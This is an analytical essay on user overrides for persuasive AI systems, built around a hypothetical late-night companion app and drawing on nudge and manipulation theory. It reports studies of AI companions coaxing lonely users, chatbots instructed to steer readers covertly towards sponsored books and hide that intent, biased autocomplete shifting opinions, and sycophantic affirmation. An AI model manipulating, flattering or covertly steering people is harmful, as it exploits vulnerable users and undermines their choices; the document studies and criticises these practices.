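# User Override and Agency in AI Systems That Shape Emotion or Behaviour

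## How AI systems shape behaviour, and what an override can act on

A user override is any means by which a person can stop, refuse, undo, redirect or limit in advance what a system does to them. In machinery, for example, a pilot can disconnect the autopilot and a factory worker can hit the emergency stop. Overrides are harder to use with persuasive technology, which is designed to change people's attitudes or behaviour without force, because it may alter the mood, attention or wishes of the person using it before they reach for the control. Social media feeds, chatbots, companion apps, writing assistants and mood-regulating devices all raise this problem, and their makers often respond with a switch or a settings page.

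A hypothetical companion app, a chatbot sold as a friend, partner or confidant, asks new users about loneliness, sleep and mental health. It stores every conversation and logs when they are active. One night a user's replies grow shorter and he is up past his usual bedtime, so the app infers that he is in a low mood. At 23.40 it sends a message: "I keep thinking about you. Are you all right?" He answers, and the conversation runs until one in the morning. The next night it sends another message at the same time.

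This late-night companion is invented, but apps on the market already have its features. For *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues followed a fixed script through five popular companion apps, from sign-up to cancelling the subscription. Replika opened with a long survey about the user's desires and mental health. Linky delivered unprompted messages from strangers who could have been people or AI characters. A researcher named Boine told Scientific American that two minutes after she downloaded Replika, it wrote "I miss you" and offered a selfie. Rauh and colleagues cite a count of 337 active companion apps in July 2025, up from 16 in 2022.

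### The influence loop

The late-night companion runs a loop of four steps. It observes the words the person types, the hour, and how long they take to reply. It infers a state from these signals, in this case a low mood. It then chooses the output that best serves an objective its maker has set. Finally, it observes the person's response, which begins the next round.

Decision theory has a compact way of writing the choice in the third step. Let *s* be the inferred state, *a* one of the outputs available, *s′* a state that might follow, P(*s′* | *a*, *s*) the system's estimate of how likely that is, and U(*a*, *s′*) the reward if it happens. The expected reward of an output is then

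E(*a* | *s*) = Σ P(*s′* | *a*, *s*) × U(*a*, *s′*)

where the sum runs over all the states that might follow, and the system picks the output with the highest total.

In this made-up example, the maker rewards the app for each minute of conversation. If the app stays silent, there is a 5% chance that the user opens it anyway and talks for 20 minutes, an expected reward of 1 minute. Suggesting a breathing exercise has a 30% chance of producing a 5-minute session, or 1.5 minutes. The message "I keep thinking about you" has a 40% chance of starting a 30-minute conversation, or 12 minutes, so the app sends it. The calculation leaves out sleep, so the app can keep lonely people awake even if nobody at the company decided that it should. If the maker had rewarded hours slept instead, the app would probably have stayed silent, given the same data and inference.

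Real systems seldom list every outcome in this way. Many use past responses to learn a rule that maps a situation directly to an expected reward. Companies also test versions of a product on large groups of users and keep whichever performs better. The loop therefore runs quickly within one person's conversations and profile, and slowly across all users as the company tests and retrains. One person's override can affect the quick loop but makes almost no difference to the slow one.

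Outsiders can rarely read a system's objective and have to infer it from revenue and behaviour. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), which covers the manipulative replies some companions give when users say goodbye, notes that such apps earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, so engagement feeds directly into revenue. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had romantic relationships with AI companions between the ages of 18 and 25, most of whom also shared excerpts of their chats. The companions coaxed them into further conversation, claimed to need their care and pushed to escalate the relationship. Chen and Hiniker attribute this to companies profiting when users invest in the relationship. The chat excerpts are good evidence of what the companions wrote but weaker evidence of why, since a model can pick up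 clinging behaviour from its training text without anyone having rewarded it. A sample of 16, recruited partly from people who had posted about their companions, also cannot establish how common the behaviour is.

### What different systems change

The same loop runs in products that affect different things. A recommender system is software that chooses and orders what each user sees in a feed. It changes attention first and beliefs more slowly, as a reader who keeps seeing one opinion may come to think most people hold it. Conversational assistants affect beliefs and decisions through their answers and advice. Their best-known distortion is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter users even when the users are wrong. Companion apps mainly affect mood, attachment and how people spend their evenings.

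Writing assistants change a person's text and so change how that person comes across to others. One participant in *Pragmatic Tools or Empowering Friends?* (2025), a study in which writers helped design AI writing companions, complained that the tool "violently changes" the writing to a certain style.

Some people install software because they want it to persuade them, as with many health and productivity apps. The assistant in *State Your Intention to Steer Your Attention* (2025) compares what users are doing on a device with what they meant to do, praises them when they are focused and warns them when they drift. Its underlying model is prompted to write like a friendly mother. Because influence is the service this assistant provides, a user who overrides every warning has in effect switched it off.

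Devices that regulate mood intervene most directly, without presenting a message that the person could consider and reject. They measure a bodily signal such as heart rate or brain activity and respond with light, sound or electrical stimulation. Experimental implants for depression adjust their current in response to activity recorded in the patient's brain.

### Five kinds of override

Controls over these systems fall into five kinds, and each acts on a different point of the loop.

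| Override | In the late-night companion | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Stop or leave | Closing the chat, deleting the app | The whole loop, for as long as the person stays away |
| Refuse one output | Dismissing tonight's message | The output, after the system has chosen it |
| Undo | Deleting a stored memory or a wrong inference about mood | What earlier rounds left behind |
| Change the goal or the data | Asking for help with sleep in place of company; switching off mood inference | Observation, inference and objective |
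| Set limits in advance | Allowing no messages after 23.00 | The range of outputs open to the system |

Refusal is the weakest of the five because it leaves the loop intact and gives the system data on which wording and timing did not work. After a user dismisses one message, the next day's may come earlier or sound sadder. Undoing depends on what the system has changed. A writer can restore yesterday's paragraph exactly, but the companion's user can't recover a night's sleep or reverse a conversation's effect on his feelings about the app by erasing the record of it.

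Changing the system's goal or data acts earlier in the loop, and users ask for this kind of control. *Pragmatic Tools or Empowering Friends?* reports that three writers proposed a sliding scale for how friendly or harsh the tool's criticism should be, and one wanted an option to disable its emotional elements when in a hurry. But such a control needs something to act on. If the system's objective is a learned rule for maximising minutes of use, a warmth slider changes the tone of its messages but not their purpose.

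Limits set in advance restrict the possible outputs before the system chooses one. In the worked example, a ban on messages after 23.00 leaves silence as the only option, however good the system's estimates are. *Deco* (2026), a design for companions based on objects that people cherish, lets the user set how often the companion sends unprompted messages. Its designers also restrict those messages to positive or neutral moods so that the companion does not become a nuisance. That second limit may protect the user just as well, but it is not an override, because the user did not set it and may not be able to change it.

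### Control, agency and autonomy

A person has control over a system, in the narrow sense, when adjusting a setting changes what the system does. Agency is the broader capacity to act on one's intentions and make a difference by doing so. Autonomy means governing one's life by one's own desires and reasons. The feeling of control is a state of mind that a person can have without control, agency or autonomy.

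Control and agency can differ in the late-night case. A user who bans messages after 23.00 and then receives none has control. If he banned them in order to sleep, and does sleep, he has also exercised agency. Another user leaves the messages on because months of them have taught her to dread a silent phone. Her switch works, but it is doubtful whether she is acting on a desire of her own. A third user moves a slider marked "less clingy" and is reassured, although it removes only the emojis.

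Makers can supply control in the narrow sense by adding a setting. They can supply the feeling of it more cheaply still.

### From persuasive computers to learning agents

In 1997, a group at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction, agreed to call the study of computers as persuaders "captology", from "computers as persuasive technologies". *Persuasive Computers* (Fogg, 1998) defines persuasion as "an attempt to shape, reinforce, or change behaviors, feelings, or thoughts". An attempt requires an intention, so a rainstorm that sends people out to buy umbrellas does not persuade them. In Fogg's view machines have no intentions, so a computer counts as persuasive only when people supply one. The intention may come from those who make the technology, from those who give it to someone else (a mother gives her son an electronic organiser, hoping that he will become more orderly), or from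 users who adopt it to change themselves. Fogg called the last kind autogenous. One of the paper's examples, a heart-rate monitor that sounds an alarm when the pulse leaves a pre-set zone, shows that influence and advance limits can fit together easily when the aim is the user's own. The late-night companion serves both the user's wish to feel less lonely and the company's wish for revenue, and these can conflict after 23.40.

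Fogg also distinguished three ways computers function: as tools that extend what people can do, as media that provide experiences, and as social actors that create relationships. The third role has since spread well beyond chatbots. *Designing Social Actors* (Alberts, 2024) describes a smartphone user's morning, in which her therapy chatbot, meditation app, language course, games and shopping apps variously address her as a friend, a disappointment or a customer. Each product has its own loop and settings, so overriding one leaves the others unchanged.

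Fogg asked designers at least to avoid deception, respect privacy and enhance personal freedom, but he put most trust in educating the public. *Toward an Ethics of Persuasive Technology* (Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander, 1999) went further, with eight principles. The outcome and the motive must each be ones that would be ethical without the technology. Creators must take responsibility for every reasonably predictable result. They must respect users' privacy as much as their own, and any technology that passes personal information to third parties calls for close scrutiny. They should disclose their motives, methods and intended outcomes, unless disclosure would seriously undermine an otherwise ethical goal. The technology must not misinform. The last principle, a golden rule, is that creators should never try to persuade people of anything they themselves would not consent to be persuaded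 of.

None of Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander's eight rules requires an override. But they say that active persuasive technologies should be to some degree under the control of the person they persuade, or at least responsive to that person, and that giving only the appearance of control breaks the rule against misinforming. They mention a switch once, as a possible emergency shut-off for a simulated baby that might cry all night before a teenager's exam. They seem to have assumed that people could stop using the technology.

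Both papers assume a human persuader with a plan. In 2018, Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman dropped that assumption. Their model needs only a software agent whose reward depends on what a user does, and a user with goals of their own. The agent picks the action with the highest expected reward, as in the formula above, and learns from the result. It may find an effective tactic that no designer thought of, which makes it somewhat harder to apply a rule that holds designers responsible for what they could reasonably predict.

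The model separates four ways of steering a user. Coercion removes options or attaches conditions to them. For example, HiWaifu, one of the apps Rauh and colleagues examined, plays a full-screen video advertisement every time the user opens a chat. Deception leaves the options in place but gives the user false beliefs about their outcomes, as clickbait does. In trading, the agent offers something that serves both the user's goal and its own reward, such as an article the reader is glad to have found. Nudging changes how the options appear and works on habits and biases, without misrepresenting the options or changing their value.

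The app's message at 23.40 is a trade for a user who wanted company, and a nudge timed to a weak moment for one who wanted to sleep. It is deception if the user believes that the app really has been thinking about him. The choice of control depends on which of these is happening. An off switch suits a nudge, provided that the user notices the nudge and can act in time. It does little against deception, because a user with a false belief sees no reason to use it. A coerced user may know exactly what is happening but have no option worth taking, so the control has to restore one.

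Nudges can also adapt to the individual. Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman cite studies by Matz and colleagues, covering 3.5 million people, in which advertisements matched to a person's psychological traits drew up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or unpersonalised ones. These figures are for single messages, and an AI companion sends thousands. In Burr and colleagues' model, the user also learns over time, and repeated rewards may change what he believes and wants. In 2018 they thought the evidence on addiction was too thin to settle the question.

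Their more troubling point concerns what the agent learns from users' responses. Cristianini had earlier worked with Hensinger and Flaounas on a program that learned which news stories readers click on, using only titles and short descriptions. When they ranked 33 news outlets by the learned preferences of the BBC's audience, the *Daily Mirror*, the *Daily Mail* and the *Sun* came out above the BBC. Perhaps the program had learned what tempts these readers rather than what they want. A less worrying explanation is that people may choose a news source for its reliability but a headline for its appeal, and the program had no data on how they choose sources. Either way, clicks are a poor guide to the goals readers would choose for the agent, and an agent that relies on them will count a reply at midnight as a success.

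An override of any of the five kinds therefore has to face these questions:

- Can a person who does not want to go along with the influence resist it without effort?
- Does the person notice the influence, and does a warning help?
- Can the person find the control, does it stay as they set it, and does it do what its label promises?
- Can the person leave when the system asks them to stay?
- Does a limit that the person set earlier hold when they want to break it?
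- Is the wish to override, or not to, the person's own?
- Does the system, or the company behind it, gain when nobody overrides it?
- What protects the people who never touch the control?

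## When an influence can be resisted

People hardly need an override if they can ignore a system's influence without effort, but if they can resist it only with great effort, they may be too tired or upset to use one. Philosophers developed much of this distinction in a debate about nudges.

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the term "nudge" in a 2008 book. In one of their examples, a cafeteria manager puts healthy food at eye level at the start of the queue and unhealthy food at the end, where people see it least. Customers buy more healthy food but can still choose anything on offer. Thaler and Sunstein wrote that an influence must be "easy and cheap to avoid" to count as a mere nudge, but they admitted that they had no clear definition of "easily avoided".

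### Why open options are not enough

Saghai (2013), in *Salvaging the concept of nudge*, argues that an influence preserves freedom of choice only if the person keeps at least the options they had before and remains substantially in control of what they do.

The late-night companion's message meets the condition about options because the user can still answer, ignore the message, silence the phone or delete the app. But the message has changed how he sees those options, and not replying now seems unkind. Such an influence can be hard to avoid even though every alternative is still available.

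Saghai borrowed a scale of control from the bioethicists Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp. It runs from coercion, which is fully controlling, to rational persuasion, which is not controlling at all because the person willingly accepts the reasons offered. Influences that use neither threats nor reasons fall in between, and Faden and Beauchamp had not said how mild these must be to leave a person in control. Saghai proposed that A's influence to get B to do something is substantially noncontrolling when B could easily not do it if she did not want to.

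An influence is resistible if a person who does not want to go along can oppose the pressure, and easily resistible if she can do so without effort. Saghai calls an influence a "nudge" only if it is easily resistible. An influence that uses the same techniques and leaves the same options open, but takes effort to resist, is a "behavioural prod". One example is a television advertisement for a medicine in which a monotonous voice reads out the side effects over pictures of butterflies and happy people. Viewers can concentrate on the voice, but only with effort. Saghai expects marketers to prefer prods, because limiting themselves to nudges takes a self-restraint that is hard to reconcile with maximising profit.

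### Three conditions for easy resistance

Saghai then breaks down the ability to resist easily. A person has it when:

1. she has the capacity to become aware of the pressure on her;
2. she has the capacity to inhibit the tendency that the influence has triggered;
3. no influence or circumstance significantly undermines her relatively effortless use of those two capacities.

To resist an influence, a person must first notice it. According to the psychological research that Saghai relies on, the mind monitors its own responses below the level of awareness and draws attention to behaviour that does not match the person's aims. People seldom scrutinise a response that feels right, so those with strong, settled preferences are the most likely to notice that something is wrong. A user who has resolved to be asleep by eleven may feel a jolt as he reaches for the phone at 23.40. Someone with no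 fixed bedtime gets no such signal, and the message "I keep thinking about you" feels right to him because it sounds like a friend's concern. To notice the influence, he has to recognise the message as pressure to start a conversation, not just see it.

The companion's user must then hold back. For Saghai, the capacity to inhibit includes both willpower and the ability to stop a spontaneous mistake in reasoning. The user may need willpower to leave the phone where it is, and the second ability to dismiss the thought that somebody is waiting anxiously for an answer.

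In practice, the condition about circumstances rules out the most influences. Saghai lists the main things that weaken resistance: time pressure, stress, submission to perceived authority, fatigue, anxiety, mental load and distraction. An influence fails the test if it creates such a state or targets someone who is already in one. The companion targets a user who is already tired and low, at a moment the app picked because the data predict a long conversation. A system that learns its timing from past replies will tend to find the hours when people resist least, even if it doesn't measure fatigue. The same message might be easy to ignore at noon but hard at 23.40, so a company cannot establish that it is harmless by reviewing its wording.

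Whether an influence can be resisted also depends on who receives it. When an influence reaches a whole population, Saghai judges the effort needed to resist it by what we can expect of a normal member of that group. Mathematicians, for instance, can resist misleading statistics more easily than most people. A policy that merely nudges the majority may be much harder for a more vulnerable minority to resist, and Saghai holds its designers responsible for that effect if they could reasonably have predicted it. The companion's maker asks users about loneliness and sleep when they sign up, so it has little basis for claiming that it couldn't have predicted such an effect.

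Different overrides help with different conditions. A notice explaining that the app times its messages to get replies could help the user recognise the pressure. A button for dismissing the message doesn't help him if he is too tired to want to press it. If he blocks messages after 23.00 ahead of time, one afternoon, he won't have to resist them while tired.

### When the influence creates the wish

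The test depends on the person already having a relevant wish. Saghai describes three ways an influence can relate to what a person already wants. It can counter an existing aim, as when the message reaches someone who means to sleep. It can facilitate one, as when the message reaches someone who wanted company but felt too awkward to open the app. Or it can shape a new preference, when the person had no view and could not have derived one from their earlier beliefs, goals and desires.

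The criterion of easy resistibility does not apply to shaping. An influence is easily resistible if a person could effortlessly refuse it when she did not want to go along, but someone who is indifferent has no wish to refuse. Saghai concluded that such influences are not nudges because they are not substantially noncontrolling, though they may not be substantially controlling either. This exclusion seemed minor in public health, where most people already have some view about food or exercise, and Saghai thought it debatable how often health campaigns create preferences from nothing.

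Testing whether a user can resist a single message misses more when the system works on feelings. When a user signs up for an AI companion, he neither wants nor dreads a nightly message from its character, because he has never met it. Three months later he waits for it. Perhaps no single message ever went against a wish he had at the time. Tonight's message may pass if we test it alone, since he could put the phone down without much trouble if he wanted to. But he no longer wants to, partly because of the earlier messages.

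Most real cases, however, mix facilitating a desire with shaping one. A lonely person already wants company, and some of his fondness for the app comes from that desire. The app facilitates his wish for company but also shapes his attachment to one product, and the test can cover only the facilitation.

A person can try to inhibit a tendency to reach for a phone or believe a claim. It is unclear what they would inhibit when a device acts directly on mood, for example when electrical stimulation has already made them calmer. Their only way to resist may be to switch the device off, and they would make that decision in the mood it has produced.

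### What the critics objected to

In *Why couldn't I be nudged to dislike a Big Mac?*, one of several commentaries on the article, Bovens asked what "if she wanted to" means. The phrase must refer to a second-order desire, a desire about one's own desires, because someone who wants a Pepsi more than a Coke can simply have one. On this reading, an advertising campaign is controlling if people cannot resist their desire for Coke even when they would rather not have that desire.

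Bovens then applied Saghai's test to two hypothetical campaigns that few people would resent. In the first, a healthy-eating campaign works so well that people who used to eat a Big Mac for breakfast no longer could, even if they wanted to. In the second, parents who once hit their children in a rage can no longer do it after a campaign against child abuse. The test would count both campaigns as controlling, but Bovens thought neither failed to respect anyone's freedom of choice.

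Bovens suggested that what matters instead is how people change. Suppose a health secretary announces a campaign of subliminal images and lists on a website which images appear in which programmes. Viewers could find out about the influence, but they would still be upset to learn that it had coaxed them into becoming organ donors or having fewer children. People in the cafeteria come to like healthy food partly through their own choices, whereas viewers of subliminal images have no part in bringing about the change.

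The late-night companion falls somewhere between the two. Its user wrote his own replies, so he helped to author his attachment, but the app set the times and opening messages of their conversations to increase the time he spent on it. Bovens doesn't say how much authorship is enough, which makes his idea hard to turn into a rule for designers. But his idea explains better than Saghai's original test why direct stimulation of mood is troubling even when the patient likes the result.

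A different doubt comes from Wertheimer, in *Should ‘nudge’ be salvaged?*. People might easily be able to resist an influence and yet almost always choose not to, in which case a high success rate would not prove that the influence controls them. Companies that run persuasive systems mostly have data on success rates. If 40% of users answer a midnight message, the figure does not show how many were glad to hear from the app and how many could not stop themselves from answering.

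Wertheimer also asked about influences that change what a person wants. A man with diabetes ignores all advice to exercise until he hears that diabetes can cause impotence, which makes him want to exercise. This case seems fairly easy because he has received a true and relevant reason that he can check. The companion's user has also changed his mind, but over three months he may not have learned any fact that favours staying up.

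Gerald Dworkin and Brynn Welch criticised the definitions. Dworkin argued that having a capacity differs from exercising it. Deception leaves a person able to refuse, though it may prevent her from using that ability. Welch argued that the definition of easy resistibility was inconsistent with the definition of the ability to resist easily. The two definitions do differ for a person with no prior preference. She may have every capacity on the list, but the question of what she could do "if she did not want to" does not apply to her.

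In *The concept of nudge and its moral significance*, Saghai replied with a revised definition that drops the clause about what the person wants. An influence is now substantially noncontrolling if the person can easily resist it. She can easily resist it if and only if no influence or circumstance weakens the capacities she needs to oppose it, or significantly undermines her relatively effortless use of them. In answer to Dworkin, the definition covers both damage to a capacity and interference with its use, and Saghai agreed that whether a given deception is easy to resist is an empirical question. Saghai also granted Welch that influences that create a preference may or may not be easy to resist.

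The reply renames the two capacities as recognising a conflict between goals and resolving it, and adds that recognition need not be conscious. Rats can pass up an immediate reward for a later one, and people often control themselves through habit, without deliberating. But recognising a conflict may not be enough to resolve it. For example, a voter may sense that a campaign is distorting its statistics and still not know enough to work out the truth.

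The revised test is more useful for the companion because we can now ask whether three months of nightly messages have weakened the user's ability to notice that talking until one in the morning conflicts with his other goals. But he must still have other goals for the conversation to conflict with. If he has had less to do in the evenings as his attachment has grown, he may have fewer and fewer conflicts to notice.

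Neither version of the test determines whether an influence is wrong. Saghai thinks that control matters most over choices that broadly shape a person's life, and that public health authorities need no special justification for steering trivial choices. One late-night conversation is trivial, but a few hundred can determine whom a person sees and whether he is fit for work in the morning, so someone who judges each message separately will miss the combined effect.

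### Resisting without noticing

Many writers on nudges assume that people must be able to notice an influence in order to resist it easily. De Marco and Douglas (2023), in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*, assembled the assumption into an argument:

1. A nudge is permissible only if it is easy to resist.
2. A nudge is easy to resist only if the person can easily become aware of it.
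3. A person can easily become aware of a nudge only if it is transparent.
4. Therefore, a nudge is permissible only if it is transparent.

If the argument were sound, companies would have to disclose their nudges to keep them resistible. Whether it is sound depends partly on what "transparent" means, and De Marco and Douglas found four meanings in use.

| Kind of transparency | What it requires | In the late-night companion |
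|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical disclosure | The maker could or would defend the practice in public | The company has a justification ready if a journalist calls |
| Actual disclosure | The maker tells people about it | The sign-up page explains how the app times its messages |
| Hypothetical awareness | A watchful person could easily become aware of it | A user could spot the pattern by scrolling back through old messages |
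| Actual awareness | The person is aware of it | The user thinks of the pattern as he reads tonight's message |

Transparency can also concern what the surroundings are like, what effect they have, and whether someone arranged them for that effect. The user can see that the message came at 23.40, but he may not know that messages at this hour draw more replies. Whether someone arranged the timing is harder to answer for a learning system, because the company chose to reward the system for minutes of use, but perhaps nobody chose to send the message at 23.40.

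The step from awareness to transparency holds almost by definition if "transparent" means that a watchful person could easily become aware of the nudge. It fails if the word means only that the company is willing to defend itself, because that willingness doesn't make users aware of the nudge. De Marco and Douglas mainly dispute the claim that a nudge must be easy to notice to be easy to resist.

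In their counterexample, Giovanni, the head of a company, wants his staff to buy expensive, unhealthy snacks, so he has the cafeteria place them at eye level without telling any of the office staff. Jacob, who works there, has avoided unhealthy food for years because he wants an athletic body. He looks for something healthier and takes it. He does not know that the position of food affects anyone's choices, and he could not easily find out what Giovanni has done. Yet he seems to have resisted the nudge easily.

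The snacks never tempted Jacob, so a critic might reply that he had nothing to resist. De Marco and Douglas therefore add Liliana, a colleague on a diet who is tempted and knows no more about Giovanni's scheme than Jacob does. She reminds herself why she made her plan, leaves the snack and pays for her meal. In another version, she imagines that the chocolate pudding is mud, and her craving fades.

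De Marco and Douglas hold that a person resists a nudge towards some act if they are exposed to it and intentionally do something contrary to it, even without knowing about the nudge. They accept that a person can also resist by intending to defy the nudge, which does require knowing about it, but deny that this is the only way. If it were, a nudge with a tiny effect, which people easily act against for their own reasons, would count as hard to resist merely because they had not noticed it. It is difficult to believe that such a nudge is seriously wrong.

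Jacob's case is a successful counterexample to the claim that people must be aware of an influence to resist it. It is also consistent with Saghai's later view that people can control themselves by habit. But it does not show that secrecy is harmless. De Marco and Douglas limit their argument to single nudges aimed at single people, and they leave open other reasons for transparency, such as holding the nudger to account.

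Jacob also has two advantages that the companion's user lacks. He has had his goal for years, and he knows directly from it what to do when he sees the snacks. The snacks also stay where Giovanni put them, while the companion adjusts after each refusal. Software that asks people what they intend to do and then reminds them may give them some of the first advantage, but it would do little about the companion's adjustments.

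De Marco and Douglas doubt that disclosing an influence generally makes it easier to resist. The few experiments they cite have often found that nudges work just as well when people know about them. Disclosure may even strengthen the influence. If an employer enrols staff in a pension by default and explains that it did so to raise their savings, staff may take the explanation as expert advice and become less likely to opt out. Similarly, an AI companion that disclosed "I write at this hour because you seem low" might strike its user as more caring than before.

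### Hidden influence and careless influence

Secrecy may still be wrong for a reason unrelated to effort. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. Persuasion and coercion are open, so the target understands what is happening, even when a threat leaves only one acceptable choice. A manipulator interferes with how the target decides, so that the target acts without understanding why.

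Susser and colleagues compare two cases about someone who loves martinis but ought not to drink. In the first, friends show off fine martinis in front of the person, who gives in. In the second, different friends secretly plan to keep the person sober and post articles about alcohol and weight gain where the person is sure to see them. The person reads them and stays sober. Susser and colleagues find manipulation only in the second case, although it led to the better decision. The person knew about the temptation in the first case and could weigh it, but didn't know about the plan in the second and thought the decision was their own.

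An influence can be partly visible and still count as hidden. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum describe a hidden influence as one that people are not conscious of and could not easily become conscious of if they tried to understand their decision. An influence is not hidden merely because people do not know every psychological mechanism behind it. A smoker who sees a gruesome picture on a cigarette packet understands roughly who put it there and why. If it turned out that alcohol companies had bribed officials to print the pictures so that smokers would take up drinking, Susser and colleagues would call the influence hidden, because the smoker's usually reliable assumption about the pictures' source and purpose would be wrong.

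In a real case, Uber drivers who tried to log off received messages such as "you're $10 away from making $330!" Susser and colleagues judge these pushy but not manipulative, since drivers could see what the company was doing and the messages were not closely targeted. They would judge the messages manipulative if Uber secretly timed them to drivers' unpaid bills. The late-night companion resembles this hypothetical version, because its user sees an invitation to talk but does not see that it was timed using a guess about his mood.

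Asking whether an influence is hidden gives different results from asking whether it is easy to resist. Susser and colleagues regard the cafeteria's eye-level display as plausibly manipulative, though perhaps justified, because it works outside people's awareness. Saghai counts it as a nudge because people can easily take something else. Giovanni's use of snacks to influence Jacob is also hidden but easy to resist. When an AI companion begs its user not to leave, the influence is open, but the user may find it very hard to refuse.

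Susser and colleagues deny that open pressure of this kind is manipulation. They argue that if a person knows someone is trying to make her feel guilty and cannot resist, she has been coerced. If she can resist but doesn't, then on their view she has been moved by bad reasons. But this argument leaves out the middle of Saghai's scale, where a person can resist an influence only with effort. A tired person who gives in to such an influence has not been threatened or persuaded by a reason.

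Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, rejects the hidden-influence account, on which manipulation must be secret, and offers the manipulative guilt trip as a counterexample. Klenk explains that the account is attractive because it seems to solve a puzzle about open influence. If the target sees the influence and goes along willingly, it is hard to say what is wrong, and if the target goes along unwillingly, the influence looks like coercion rather than a separate category. Requiring secrecy avoids this problem, but it excludes open cases that most people would call manipulative.

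Klenk proposes instead that manipulation is sometimes hidden but always careless. Carelessness is a fault in how the influencer acts, so it does not depend on what the target can see. In the everyday sense of the word, a company is careless if it rewards an app for time spent in conversation and never considers whether users have good reason to stay up talking.

The difference matters for learning systems because Susser and colleagues require the hiding to be intentional. Perhaps nobody at the company decided to hide the link between low mood and late messages, or even knew about it. It is then unclear whether the hidden-influence account applies to the companion, whereas failing to check what the app has learned is a natural example of carelessness. The remedies also differ, because a company could end a hidden influence by explaining it to users, but to stop being careless it would have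 to change how it chooses its messages.

### Whether manipulation takes away autonomy

People usually worry about manipulation because it takes away their autonomy. Susser and colleagues think it leads people to pursue ends they have not chosen, for reasons that are not their own. Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and Online Manipulation*, object that manipulation does not involve a loss of autonomy by definition, in the way that being a bachelor involves being unmarried. They think the link is like the one between bottles and plastic. Even if most bottles are plastic, one still has to look at a particular bottle to know whether it is.

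Klenk and Hancock support this with an imaginary app called Breakthrough, whose maker values autonomy above all else. The app reminds people of their goals, points out where social expectations have influenced them, and prompts them to revise their motives, partly based on what its algorithm rates as good reasons. Cordula uses it avidly. She drops several old friends, whose company now seems merely conventional to her, and trains for a triathlon. She has thought about her reasons and endorses them, so she counts as autonomous on the main theories that Klenk and Hancock consider. Yet the app's influence on her seems excessive, and they conclude that it manipulates her.

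The example is not decisive. Cordula chose the app for this purpose, and it works more or less openly, so a defender of the hidden-influence account can say that she is autonomous because nobody has manipulated her.

Klenk and Hancock also argue more generally that a theory requiring every step of a person's reflection to be free of manipulation would make autonomy far too hard to achieve. Whenever someone endorses an action on reflection, we can ask how she came to endorse it, whether her reasons were her own, and so on without end. Manipulation can enter at any of these steps.

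If Klenk and Hancock are right, a critic who shows that the late-night companion's messages are manipulative still needs separate evidence that the user has lost autonomy. They call for research into the experiences that lead people to feel that technology has compromised their autonomy. Reports of such feelings will not be enough, because a deeply attached user may feel entirely free. A stronger study would first ask users when they want to stop talking at night, then switch off the late messages for a random half of them and compare how often people in each group stop at the time they chose.

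## Whether people notice the influence, and whether warnings help

People have little reason to override an influence they have not noticed. The usual remedy is disclosure, which means telling users that a system is an AI, is sponsored, or is trying to influence them. De Marco and Douglas doubted that disclosure makes nudges easier to resist, but they had evidence from only a few experiments. In 2026, researchers published tests of warnings on chatbots and writing assistants with thousands of participants. Some warnings made almost no difference, while others reduced the influence by about half or more.

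### How much people notice

Shopping is a good setting for measuring whether people notice influence, because researchers can decide which products to promote and then ask people to identify them. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular eBook readers choose one book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. The researchers marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so sponsorship was unrelated to quality or the reader's taste. Someone choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

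One group used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top, and 22.4% of them picked one. A second group talked to a chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally, and 26.8% picked one, a difference small enough to be chance. For a third group, the researchers instructed the chatbot to steer people towards the sponsored books, and 61.2% picked one. Nearly all of the increase therefore came from the instruction to persuade rather than the chat format. The five models tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, were about equally effective at steering people.

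Salvi and colleagues then asked whether the system had favoured any products and, if so, which. Only 22.3% of the third group reported any bias. When those people named a product, they were right about 80% of the time, which gives the whole group an average detection score of 17.9%. When the researchers also told the chatbot to hide its intent, the score fell to 9.5%. The share of people who chose a sponsored book also fell, to 40.7%, but that is still twice the chance rate.

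The chatbots' tactics may explain why so few people noticed the influence. The models praised sponsored books lavishly, but people were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the models described the other books flatly or attached caveats to them. Underselling is harder to notice than lavish praise because the reader needs to know what a fair description of the book would look like.

AI can also influence people while they write down their own opinions. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,582 participants. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in schools. One group wrote without help, and another had an autocomplete tool that suggested phrases of about 24 words in favour of testing, which they could accept by pressing Tab. A third group read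 the tool's arguments as a list before writing.

Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that people who wrote with an AI autocomplete tool ended up nearly half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote alone. A list of the arguments had a weaker effect, so the information in the suggestions cannot account for all of the shift. Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% of users who accepted none of the tool's words. Yet most users called the suggestions reasonable and balanced, and most denied that the tool had influenced them.

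Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, studied how this happens by interviewing 19 people while replaying each person's writing session, and by analysing logs from 1,291 sessions. The suggestions appeared after a pause of about two seconds, often before the writer had finished thinking. Writers then spent their effort judging the suggestion instead of searching their own memory for ideas. Topics the tool suggested were more likely to appear in the finished essay, even after the researchers accounted for text the writer had accepted directly. The writers felt in full control because they could always edit the result. This override let them change the wording, but by then the suggestion had already supplied the idea.

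Sycophancy is also hard to spot because it resembles support. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models rarely wrote outright that the user was right. Stanford Report's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) gives the example of someone who had spent two years pretending to a girlfriend that they were unemployed. A model replied that this seemed to "stem from a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics" of the relationship.

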